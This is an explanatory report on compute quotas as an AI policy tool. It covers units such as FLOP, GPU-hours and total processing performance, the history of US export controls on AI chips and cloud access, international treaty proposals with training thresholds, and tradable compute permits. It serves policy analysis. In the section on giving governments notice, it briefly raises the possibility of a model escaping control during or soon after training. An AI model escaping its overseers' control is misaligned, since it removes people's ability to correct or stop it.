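# Compute quotas as a policy lever: choosing units, periods and thresholds, and setting different limits for allies and countries of concern

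## What a compute quota is

A compute quota is a limit on how much AI computing power a user may obtain, or an amount above which the user needs a license or must file a report. The user may be an account, a research project, a company, a data center or a country. Cloud companies set these limits for commercial reasons. Governments set them mostly through export controls, which are rules on what people may send abroad and to whom.

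Suppose a cloud company fills a data center in Japan with advanced American AI chips and rents them out over the internet, and one of its customers is the local subsidiary of a Chinese company. Under a US regulation in effect since November 19, 2026, this arrangement needs a US government license only if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Above that amount, the cloud company needs the license even though the chips stay in Japan and the customer never touches them.

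### Compute, chips and the cloud

Compute is computing power used to train or run AI systems. During training, a model learns from large amounts of data. Inference is the later stage, when the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks. Both stages require enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations, and an AI chip is a processor that can do many of them at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first developed for drawing images.

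Developers train and run the most advanced AI systems in data centers that house tens of thousands of chips, along with the networks, power and cooling the chips need (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). These data centers have high upfront costs, so many developers rent computing hardware instead. Unlike someone who subscribes to a finished chatbot, a customer who rents hardware decides what to run on it. Renting matters for quotas because it lets a company use thousands of chips without buying or importing them.

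Compute is only one of the ingredients of an AI system. The others are data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the four on properties that a regulator would care about, and rated compute high on every one:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
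| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Can someone withhold it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Can someone measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Do few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are judgments, but the reasons for them are fairly concrete. A cluster of thousands of chips draws a lot of power and is hard to hide. A seller can refuse to hand over a physical chip, whereas a published algorithm can spread to anyone who reads it. Chips are countable and have known specifications. They also come from very few suppliers. In early 2024, when Sastry and colleagues were writing, TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center GPUs.

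Compute does not measure how dangerous a model is. Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms can achieve the same capability with less compute, and that a small specialized model may be hazardous even if it uses very little. A single copy of a trained model can also run on modest hardware. A quota is therefore better at limiting the training of large models and very large deployments than at limiting what one person does with an existing model.

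Three units are common. A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, and engineers describe the size of a training run by its total number of operations, for example 10^25 FLOP. A GPU-hour is one AI chip used or reserved for one hour, whatever its speed. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's speed, calculated by multiplying its peak trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation.

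### Commercial limits, legal caps and thresholds

People use the word "quota" for three different arrangements, and those debating compute quotas sometimes misunderstand each other because they have different ones in mind.

The most familiar compute quota is a commercial limit. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives each new account default limits on what it can use in each geographical region. A request that would exceed the limit fails, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, and the customer can then use less or ask for a higher limit. Google Cloud limits each project in a similar way, partly to protect other users from "unforeseen spikes in usage", and may raise the limit as a customer's use grows. Providers set these limits to manage their own stock of machines, and they choose their units accordingly. In a worked example from AWS, a customer with room for 192 virtual processors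 (slices of a machine's ordinary processor) can fill it with two machines of one type or a single machine of a newer type. Both options use the same amount of quota, even though the machines contain different AI chips.

AI developers also ration access to their models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, collects request limits from several companies. Anthropic, for example, allows 50 requests a minute on its lowest paid tier and 4,000 on a higher one. The survey rates such limits as ready for regulators to use now, since a provider can change a customer's limit without building anything. Providers do have the technical means, but they also choose the limits and can raise them for a good customer. A government that wanted to rely on these limits would have to take that discretion away.

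A legal cap is a limit that a government sets and the supplier cannot waive. A January 2026 US rule, printed in the Federal Register, includes one among its conditions. For certain AI chips, a company may ship to China and Macau no more than 50% of the amount of the same product that it ships to customers in the United States for use in the country. The January 2025 country quotas would also have capped the total chip performance that could go to many countries, but the US government never enforced them.

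A user may lawfully exceed a threshold if they first take a required step or report it. The license requirement in the Japanese example works this way. So did a reporting duty under Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Under that order, according to Heim and colleagues, the government was starting to require cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained highly capable models, but nobody had to stop training.

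In practice, a cap and a licensing threshold can be hard to tell apart, because their effect depends more on how officials handle applications than on the text of the regulation. A licensing threshold works as a cap if officials refuse nearly every application, and a cap works as a threshold if they grant exceptions freely.

### Capacity limits and cumulative limits

A compute quota can be a capacity limit or a cumulative limit. A capacity limit restricts how much compute a user has at any one time, for example to 500 chips. A cumulative limit restricts how much compute the user consumes over a period or in one training run, for example to 500,000 GPU-hours a year.

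A capacity limit and a cumulative limit can affect the same customer differently. Suppose one customer wants 1,000 chips for 30 days and another wants 100 chips for 300 days, so each would use 720,000 GPU-hours. A capacity limit of 500 chips blocks only the first customer, while a cumulative limit of 500,000 GPU-hours a year stops both before they finish. A third customer who runs 500 chips continuously for a year stays within the capacity limit but uses 4,380,000 GPU-hours, about six times as much as either of the others.

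Google Cloud draws a related distinction between allocation quotas, which limit how much of a resource a customer holds, and rate quotas, which limit how fast the customer consumes it over a stated period. In the policy literature, Sastry and colleagues separate the performance of a set of chips from the amount of compute used to train a particular model. The two are linked, because someone who knows what a cluster can do per second can work out whether it can train a model of a given size and roughly how long that would take. The 12,000,000 figure in the Japanese example is a capacity limit, because it is a sum of chip speeds and does not depend on the length of the rental.

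### How US export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. If an item is on the control list for a given destination, the exporter needs a license unless an exception applies. An application to export AI chips includes the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips in the order, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade rules.

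US export controls still apply to chips after they leave the country, which is how BIS, a US agency, can regulate a data center in Japan. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the phrase "the law follows the goods" to describe this. A company that ships controlled chips from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a country, may also need a license, and BIS can fine foreign resellers who ignore this requirement.

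BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. The most important for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in these places face the strictest limits. US officials call these places countries of concern.

When an export needs a license, the review policy sets how BIS decides whether to grant it. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows why its case is an exception. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its facts. Moving from one policy to the other can greatly change the flow of chips even if the threshold stays the same. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Case-by-case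 review also takes staff, and BIS is short of them. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not end the shortage.

For most of the period when cloud computing was growing, none of these rules applied to renting compute. In an advisory opinion answering a company's questions about "grid and cloud computing", BIS (2009) said that providing computational capacity is a service outside the export regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. But a provider that sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions would still be exporting those, and an American provider needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist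 certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use on a remote server without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, and no software crosses a border. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing soon afterwards, counted this as the third BIS opinion on cloud services and thought it completed the agency's guidance on them.

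One assumption in the 2009 opinion now looks outdated. The company had told BIS that a cloud provider cannot see what application a customer is running, and that nobody can tell which machine in a shared pool a given user has accessed. BIS accepted the point about shared pools and therefore held that an existing ban on remote access by nationals of five countries did not apply to them. Fifteen years later, Heim and colleagues concluded that providers can probably work out how much compute a customer's job used, and whether it was a large training run, from billing records and basic technical data that they mostly already have.

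The opinions left a large gap in US export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could still rent the same chip in a third country. BIS (2026) said the purpose of its November 2026 rule was to close this gap. The rule requires a license to export or transfer the chips when the parties know what the data center will use them for, but renting out compute is still not an export in itself. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the rule as substantially narrowing the earlier carve-out without overturning it.

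### The sequence of US rules, 2022 to 2026

- **October 7, 2022:** BIS releases its first controls on advanced AI chips and on supercomputers that use them.
- **October 25, 2023:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updates those controls.
- **October 2, 2024:** BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) creates an authorization for vetted foreign data centers.
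- **December 5, 2024:** BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) adjusts the chip controls again.
- **January 15, 2025:** BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sets country quotas.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the framework.
- **Mid-January 2026:** The House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on cloud access, as Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reports.
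- **January 15, 2026:** BIS publishes the move to case-by-case review for some chip sales to China and Macau.
- **November 19, 2026:** BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes effect and formally rescinds the 2025 framework.

Anyone who writes a compute quota has a series of choices to make. The order matters somewhat, because a number means nothing without a unit, and a unit is hard to choose before the purpose is clear:

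1. What should the quota prevent, and what happens when a user reaches it?
2. What unit does it count?
3. Whose use does it add together?
4. Over what period does it count?
5. What is the number, and who revises it as chips improve?
6. How does the limit differ between allies and countries of concern, and does it depend on where the chips are or on where the customer has its headquarters?

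## Deciding what the quota should prevent and what happens at the limit

Suppose a British company plans to train a model in a British data center using 10^25 FLOP. An official who wants to keep China behind in AI has no reason to interfere. An official who thinks nobody can yet train such models safely would stop the run, and one who only wants to know about large models would ask the company for a report. All three could call their rule a compute quota, but they would count different things and apply the rule to different people.

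Governments do not always settle the purpose before they write the rule. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the US think tank IST, Tang and Tran (2026) argue that American chip controls leave it unclear whether officials want to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth or merely influence how it develops. Capping capability would require limiting the total number of chips China has, while slowing growth would require limiting how many it adds each year. The January 2026 rule, which limits a company's shipments to China to half of what it ships to US customers, does neither exactly, because China may buy more whenever American customers do. The 2025 country quotas also had mixed aims, of which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* inferred three.

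### Keeping a rival state behind

The case for this purpose rests on how much frontier AI depends on hardware. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes amassing compute as the current route to breakthrough capabilities. A quota can serve this purpose even if the rival still builds good models, as long as the rival's developers run fewer large experiments and reach each new capability later. Limits on third countries can also help. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the 2025 country quotas as an attempt to shrink the world's surplus of chips, because some of the surplus might otherwise reach China and officials could not police every data center.

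One objection to compute limits is that they push developers to become more efficient. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) argues that US export rules pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek toward methods that use only part of a model for each query and compress what it holds in memory, and that DeepSeek then matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost. This causal claim is hard to test because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so a developer with ten times as many chips can use them too.

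A more serious objection is that quotas may push customers toward non-American chips, in which case the United States loses both the sales and its influence over what those customers do. Tang and Tran think that each new layer of monitoring or conditions gives China another reason to build its own computing industry, and shortens the time during which Washington can use China's dependence on American firms as leverage. Demand may also move to non-US cloud companies if rules on renting compute differ between countries. If renting becomes harder everywhere, some firms may buy chips instead, or smuggle them.

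The available evidence suggests that China could not replace American chip supply in 2026. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 rule would let Chinese buyers purchase just under 1 million H200s, an Nvidia chip one step below its most advanced line. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that observers expected Chinese factories to make that year, so expected output was below 500,000. A country that cannot meet its own demand has few chips to export. But this forecast dates from February 2026 and covers a single year, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese factories will make in 2028.

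China's own policy also weakens the argument for selling it more chips. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer also bought domestic chips under a "70:30" ratio, and that it cautioned firms against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. They conclude that H200 sales ease China's shortage now without keeping it dependent later. The argument that quotas push buyers to other suppliers is stronger for allies and neutral countries, where a quota may be the main reason to look for one. A rule-writer should therefore estimate the harm from losing customers separately for China and for everyone else.

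### Stopping dangerous training everywhere

Some people care much less about a developer's nationality than about what it builds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, take this view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would plausibly lead to human extinction whoever built it, because developers do not know how to give such a system reliable goals. Experts disagree about the probability, but Scher and colleagues argue that governments would not accept even a 10% chance of catastrophe from any other technology.

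A limit on one country would not achieve this purpose. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a US–China deal without wider enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years. So they drafted a treaty for the whole world, with the United States and China in charge of it. It would work as follows:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** Nobody may carry out the training run.
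- **Above 10^23 FLOP of post-training:** Nobody may carry out the run. Post-training is further training of an existing model, and this limit is mainly for models that predate the treaty.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** The developer needs approval in advance and accepts monitoring.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** The developer needs no approval.
- **Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents:** The chips must sit in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, and the government must enter them in a register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days.

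To get approval, a developer would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to give written agreement at the site before training began. The treaty's technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying capabilities, and could exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

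The proposal deliberately sets the ban below the scale at which developers were already training. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of 2025. The rationale is that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that setting the threshold too high is much worse than setting it too low. The proposal has a separate limit on post-training because many older models can be freely downloaded. A treaty could not stop people from running those models, but it could stop large modifications to them.

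The cluster size follows from the FLOP limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore exceed the approval threshold undetected, but would find it impractical to reach the ban. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would have to register. The limit is a TPP of 253,184 in US export-control terms, about one forty-seventh of the 12,000,000 in the November 2026 US rule. The US figure makes sense for limiting a rival's access to big clusters, but it would be far too high for finding every cluster that could train a prohibited model.

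Other proposals set the threshold for a ban much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, compares Scher and colleagues' thresholds with those of Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti, and Aguirre. Some of these proposals also limit computing speed, measured in FLOP per second. The H100 counts below assume that each chip performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

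| Proposal | Training: ban above | Training: license or monitor above | Speed: ban above | Speed: license or monitor above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

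The highest ban threshold is 1,000 times the lowest. Better algorithms could close that gap. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and at that rate a model that takes 10^27 FLOP now would take 10^24 in a little over six years. A data center at Miotti's speed limit would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit alone would prevent much of what the training ban is meant to prevent. At Aguirre's limit it would need less than four months. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that the proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing and proposed domestic laws.

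All of these plans need a way to deal with countries that refuse to join. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members would by default approve AI chip sales to each other and deny sales to anyone else. An outside country could still rent chips in a member country under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues would consider banning that too. If an outside country moved toward superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its chips, seize them or destroy them by military force.

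Aguirre's plan, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), is milder. Signatories would restrict exports of high-end hardware to non-signatories and could get technical help with their own AI systems. A new international agency would oversee the limits and could lower them as algorithms improved. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would be modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and build on today's chip export controls. In both plans, access to chips is the main incentive to join, and it works only while the members control the supply. Chinese chip production would matter much less to such a treaty if China were a member.

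A limit on compute may stop working if researchers keep finding ways to need less of it. Scher and colleagues accept this, and cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress in algorithms. They propose restricting such research as well, with penalties for researchers and interviews to check compliance, which would be far more intrusive than a compute quota alone. They call these restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", but see no alternative.

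Governments could also abuse a register of chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. The surveillance need not extend to home computers, at least for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a secret project would need perhaps 5–10% of the world's computers, and that no government could use that many without others noticing.

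The draft acknowledges that neither the United States nor China was ready to sign in 2025. It suggests starting with less demanding steps and adding to them as leaders become more worried. Delay would also undermine the treaty because the draft mostly limits training and leaves people free to run existing models. The draft treated this as acceptable in August 2025, when existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then. Once a model can do that kind of research, a treaty has to control how people use it, which the draft predicts will be harder and more invasive.

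### Letting users trade their allowances

Some proposals set a total and let users buy and sell shares of it, as companies already do with pollution permits. The best known is "Plan A" in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, member countries limit the growth of robot and compute production to fourfold a year, and the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports that the government sells permits to the highest bidder, holders trade them freely and citizens receive the revenue as a dividend. Plan A might extend the permits to consumer chips if production of those chips were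 on course to double.

Dividing the total between countries is the hard part. The LessWrong reviewer sees no obvious formula for the robot caps, because a per-person limit would reduce China's lead and the United States would reject a limit based on how many robots each country has when it signs. Plan A is also vague about enforcement. In the scenario, training practices end up banned everywhere, even in countries that disagree, if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider them unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this gives the powerful better information before they use force and is not really an agreement.

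Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable allowances for another reason, which is to cut energy use and help smaller companies. Their yearly limit therefore covers inference but not training. Each company would receive O × B × C free allowances, where O is the number of operations it uses, B is a benchmark for the power an operation should need, and C is an adjustment for things such as clean energy. An efficient company would have allowances left over to sell. The allowances would be free partly so that companies have less reason to move to countries without such a scheme.

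Their proof that trading reduces the number of operations depends on the price, not on the cap. In their model, a company chooses the number of operations x that maximizes −x^(−k) − ax. The first term represents the AI model's errors, which shrink as x grows, and a is the cost of an operation. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If the company can sell unused operations at a price b, the best choice falls to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is a 29% reduction when k = 1 and b = a. The size of the allowance does not appear in the result, so a tax of b on each operation would have the same effect. Because O rises with a company's own use, the total can also rise, which makes the scheme closer to an efficiency standard than to a cap.

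Trading permits suits a government that cares about total compute or its growth. A government that wants to prevent a particular dangerous run would need a separate limit on each run, because otherwise the developer with the most money can buy enough permits to carry it out.

### Giving a government notice

A government may want to know about large training runs without stopping them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) argues that a threshold on training compute suits this purpose. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the amount before the run starts and others can verify it afterwards. Large runs are also expensive, so a well-chosen threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. The paper recommends using the threshold as a filter, so that a developer that passes it has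 to report the run and test the model, and regulators act on what the tests find. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold in roughly this way, as did the revoked US executive order of 2023.

Pistillo and colleagues accept that compute is an imperfect guide to harm, but a mistake does little damage when the only consequence of reaching the limit is a report and some tests. The developer of a harmless model loses some time on paperwork, and the government can still respond to a dangerous model that it learns about in another way.

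Scher and colleagues would answer that some mistakes cannot be corrected. If a model could escape control during training or soon afterwards, a report would arrive too late to help. Much of the disagreement between the two camps therefore depends on whether officials would have time to act on what they learn. If the main dangers arise when a company releases a model to the public, they probably would have time. Belfield suggests supplementing notice with several measures, including approval before training and a further check before release, each of which moves the system closer to licensing.

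### What happens when a user reaches the limit

Four consequences are common when a customer passes a threshold: a report, a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a license requirement and a hard stop. To compare them, suppose 1,000 customers pass the threshold in a year and ten of them are doing something the government wants to prevent.

If reaching the limit only triggers a report, 990 harmless customers fill in an unnecessary form. The other ten can carry on until an official reads their forms and has the legal power to act. The threshold can be fairly low, because each unnecessary report is a small burden. But the reports contain commercial secrets, and Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed compute rules can harm privacy and concentrate power.

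A KYC check requires the provider to find out who each customer is and who owns it. It works well if the purpose depends on identity, as when a government wants to keep a rival behind. It is much less useful against dangerous training in general, since a well-known American company would pass easily. The ten customers may also pass if they rent through an intermediary, as Tang and Tran report some Chinese users have done. A low threshold also brings in academic researchers and startups, whose records someone has to store and protect.

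A license requirement makes all 1,000 customers wait. Harmless customers may lose months, particularly if the agency is as short of staff as BIS, and some will look for another supplier. Officials can also mistakenly approve a harmful customer or refuse a harmless one. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors can each refuse a run, so either country could block a harmless project to hold back a competitor.

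A hard stop ends 990 harmless projects or forces their owners to make them smaller. This is justified only if the stop is meant to prevent a very harmful outcome and the government is fairly confident that the threshold separates dangerous projects from safe ones. Scher and colleagues accept the first condition but not the second. They would rather stop many harmless runs than miss one that leads to extinction, and their exemptions are meant to reduce the burden on harmless projects.

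The choice of consequence also depends on whether the government can undo a mistake. Once a chip has reached another country, the exporter has little control over it, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. A government can therefore set a lighter consequence for renting compute than for selling chips, provided that someone monitors how customers use what they rent. It can also combine consequences, with a report or license at a low threshold and a ban at a higher one. Scher and colleagues, Miotti, and Aguirre all propose this, with the ban at 100 times the lower threshold.

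| Purpose | Unit | Period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a rival state behind | TPP of the chips its companies buy or rent | None for chips held or rented at one time; a year for new purchases | KYC checks on all large customers; a license, usually refused, for the rival's companies |
| Stop dangerous training everywhere | FLOP per training run, with a register of clusters in H100-equivalents | The whole run, including post-training | A license at a lower threshold and a hard stop at a higher one |
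| Give the government notice | FLOP per training run | The whole run, with an estimate before it starts | A report, followed by tests of the model |
| Slow the growth of total compute | H100-equivalents produced | A year | Tradable permits, with a hard stop for anyone who has none |

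## Choosing the unit: chips, GPU-hours, processing performance or operations

A company that rents 758 H100s and runs them for a year uses 6.6 million GPU-hours. The chips have a combined TPP of about 12 million and carry out roughly 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company pays about $17.6 million at one cloud company's list price. Policymakers could set a quota in chips, GPU-hours, TPP, FLOP or dollars. The choice matters because these amounts are no longer equivalent if the company changes its chips, software or supplier.

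| Unit | Who can measure it | What it misses | How a fixed limit ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Sellers, customs officers and inspectors, by counting | How fast the chips are and whether anyone is using them | Loosens with each faster generation |
| GPU-hours | Cloud providers, from their billing records | How fast the chips are | Loosens with each faster generation |
| TPP | Anyone with the manufacturer's datasheet | Time, memory, networking and actual use | Keeps pace with faster arithmetic, but loosens as software improves |
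| FLOP | The developer, or the provider by estimate | The precision of the arithmetic and the quality of the algorithm | Keeps pace with faster chips, but loosens as algorithms improve |
| Money | Accountants, from invoices | Discounts, subsidies and chips the user already owns | Loosens as prices fall |

### Chips, hours and money

Chips are the easiest unit to check, because an inspector can walk through a data center and count them. But it isn't always obvious what counts as one chip. According to NVIDIA, an owner can divide an H100 into as many as seven separate parts with 10 GB of memory each, so a cloud company could rent a single chip to seven customers. If a rule ignored partial chips, a customer could rent thousands of these parts without using any quota, so the rule has to count fractions of a chip.

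The name "H100" also covers several products. The standard version has a TPP of 15,832, while the H100 NVL has a TPP of about 13,364 and more memory. The total TPP allowed under a quota of "1,000 H100s" can therefore vary by almost a fifth unless the rule specifies the version.

An advantage of GPU-hours is that the records already exist. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that cloud companies bill their customers by the chip-hour. Regulators still have to decide whether to count hours reserved or hours used. Reserved hours match the bill, so there is little to dispute, but a customer whose chips sit idle half the time will use up its quota twice as fast as its work requires. Counting hours used is fairer to that customer, but it requires deciding whether a chip waiting for data is in use.

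A limit on spending would be convenient because every company keeps accounts, but prices differ for the same hardware. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* lists an H100 at $2.65 an hour on demand and $2.20 as "spot" capacity, which is usually cheaper because the provider can take it back at short notice. The 6.6 million GPU-hours above would cost $17.6 million at the first price and $14.6 million at the second. A company that owns its chips has no rental bill, and a government could help its developers get around a spending limit by subsidizing the price.

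A spending limit also loosens quickly as computing gets cheaper. NVIDIA reports that its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, can run one open model for $0.02 per million tokens (the pieces of words a model reads and writes), compared with $0.09 on the older generation. It also reports that better software had cut the cost on Blackwell fivefold since launch. The exact ratio between the generations is doubtful because NVIDIA sells these chips and the two ran different software in the comparison. Still, a quota of $1 million would buy several times as many tokens as before.

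One argument favors setting the threshold for the largest projects in dollars. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that training compute grew by a factor of 55 million after 2010, faster than hardware became cheaper, so frontier developers were also spending more. A fixed dollar threshold would have kept covering them, but it would have been much worse at covering a later developer who reached the same capability for less money.

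### How to calculate TPP

The US definition of TPP, in the Federal Register (2025), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these computations make up most of the work in training and running AI models. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Datasheet figures already include this doubling, so calculations based on them omit the 2.

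The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. If the two inputs have different bit lengths, the longer one counts. Chips work faster with shorter numbers but lose precision, and multiplying speed by bit length puts different formats on one scale. For example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

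NVIDIA advertises the standard H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data. The US definition excludes sparsity, so the correct figure is half as large:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit figures give the same answer, since 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832. Someone who forgot to halve the advertised speed would get 31,664 and conclude that 379 H100s reach 12,000,000 TPP, when the true number is 758.

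Controls that apply to each chip separately need a further test, because a manufacturer could split one powerful chip into several smaller ones. The US rules therefore also cover chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimeter of advanced circuitry. A quota on a customer's total TPP needs this test less, since splitting a chip does not change the total.

### Converting TPP into GPU-hours and FLOP

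The conversion from hardware to operations uses a second formula:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP in the November 2026 US rule on remote access converts as follows:

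1. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives about 758 H100s. (Strictly, the 758th chip takes the total just over the limit.)
2. A year has 8,760 hours, so 758 chips provide 6.6 million GPU-hours.
3. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so they provide about 2.39 × 10^10 chip-seconds.
4. At 16-bit precision each chip can perform 9.895 × 10^14 operations per second, which makes 2.37 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed.
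5. At 40% utilization the total is about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The first three steps need only the chip's datasheet and the length of the period, but the last two depend on assumptions about the customer's work. The same chips would perform 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilization and 1.2 × 10^25 at 50%. At 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, they would perform 1.9 × 10^25. According to NVIDIA, the H100 can switch between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation from one layer of a model to the next, so a real job may mix the two formats.

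Because of these differences, two customers could each rent 758 of the same chips for a year, pay the same amount and still fall on opposite sides of the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the ban that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

Egan and Heim recommend total operations as the unit for a know-your-customer threshold, partly because providers can convert chip-hours into operations. An estimate within a factor of two or three may be good enough for deciding which customers to check, but it is a weaker basis for a ban. The rule could address this by fixing the assumptions used in the conversion. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, an hour on an H100 would count as about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, and a provider could apply that number to every bill. Very efficient developers would perform somewhat more operations than the rule assumed, but everyone would know in advance how their usage would be counted.

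A developer can also estimate the total from the model instead of the hardware. For the usual kind of language model, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers that the model learns. Two of the six come from running the model forward, and the other four come from working out how to change each parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about:

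6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This method does not depend on the chips or on how efficiently the developer uses them. Cloud companies usually cannot apply it because they would have to know the size of the model and of the training data.

### What happens when chips get faster

NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) describes a server with eight Blackwell B200 chips. The server performs 36,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, or 4,500 trillion per chip. Multiplying 4,500 by the bit length of 8 gives each chip a TPP of 36,000. The TPP is the same at 4 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. At 16 bits, each chip performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second.

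| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| Chips within 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | 333 |
| GPU-hours those chips provide in a year | 6.6 million | 2.9 million |
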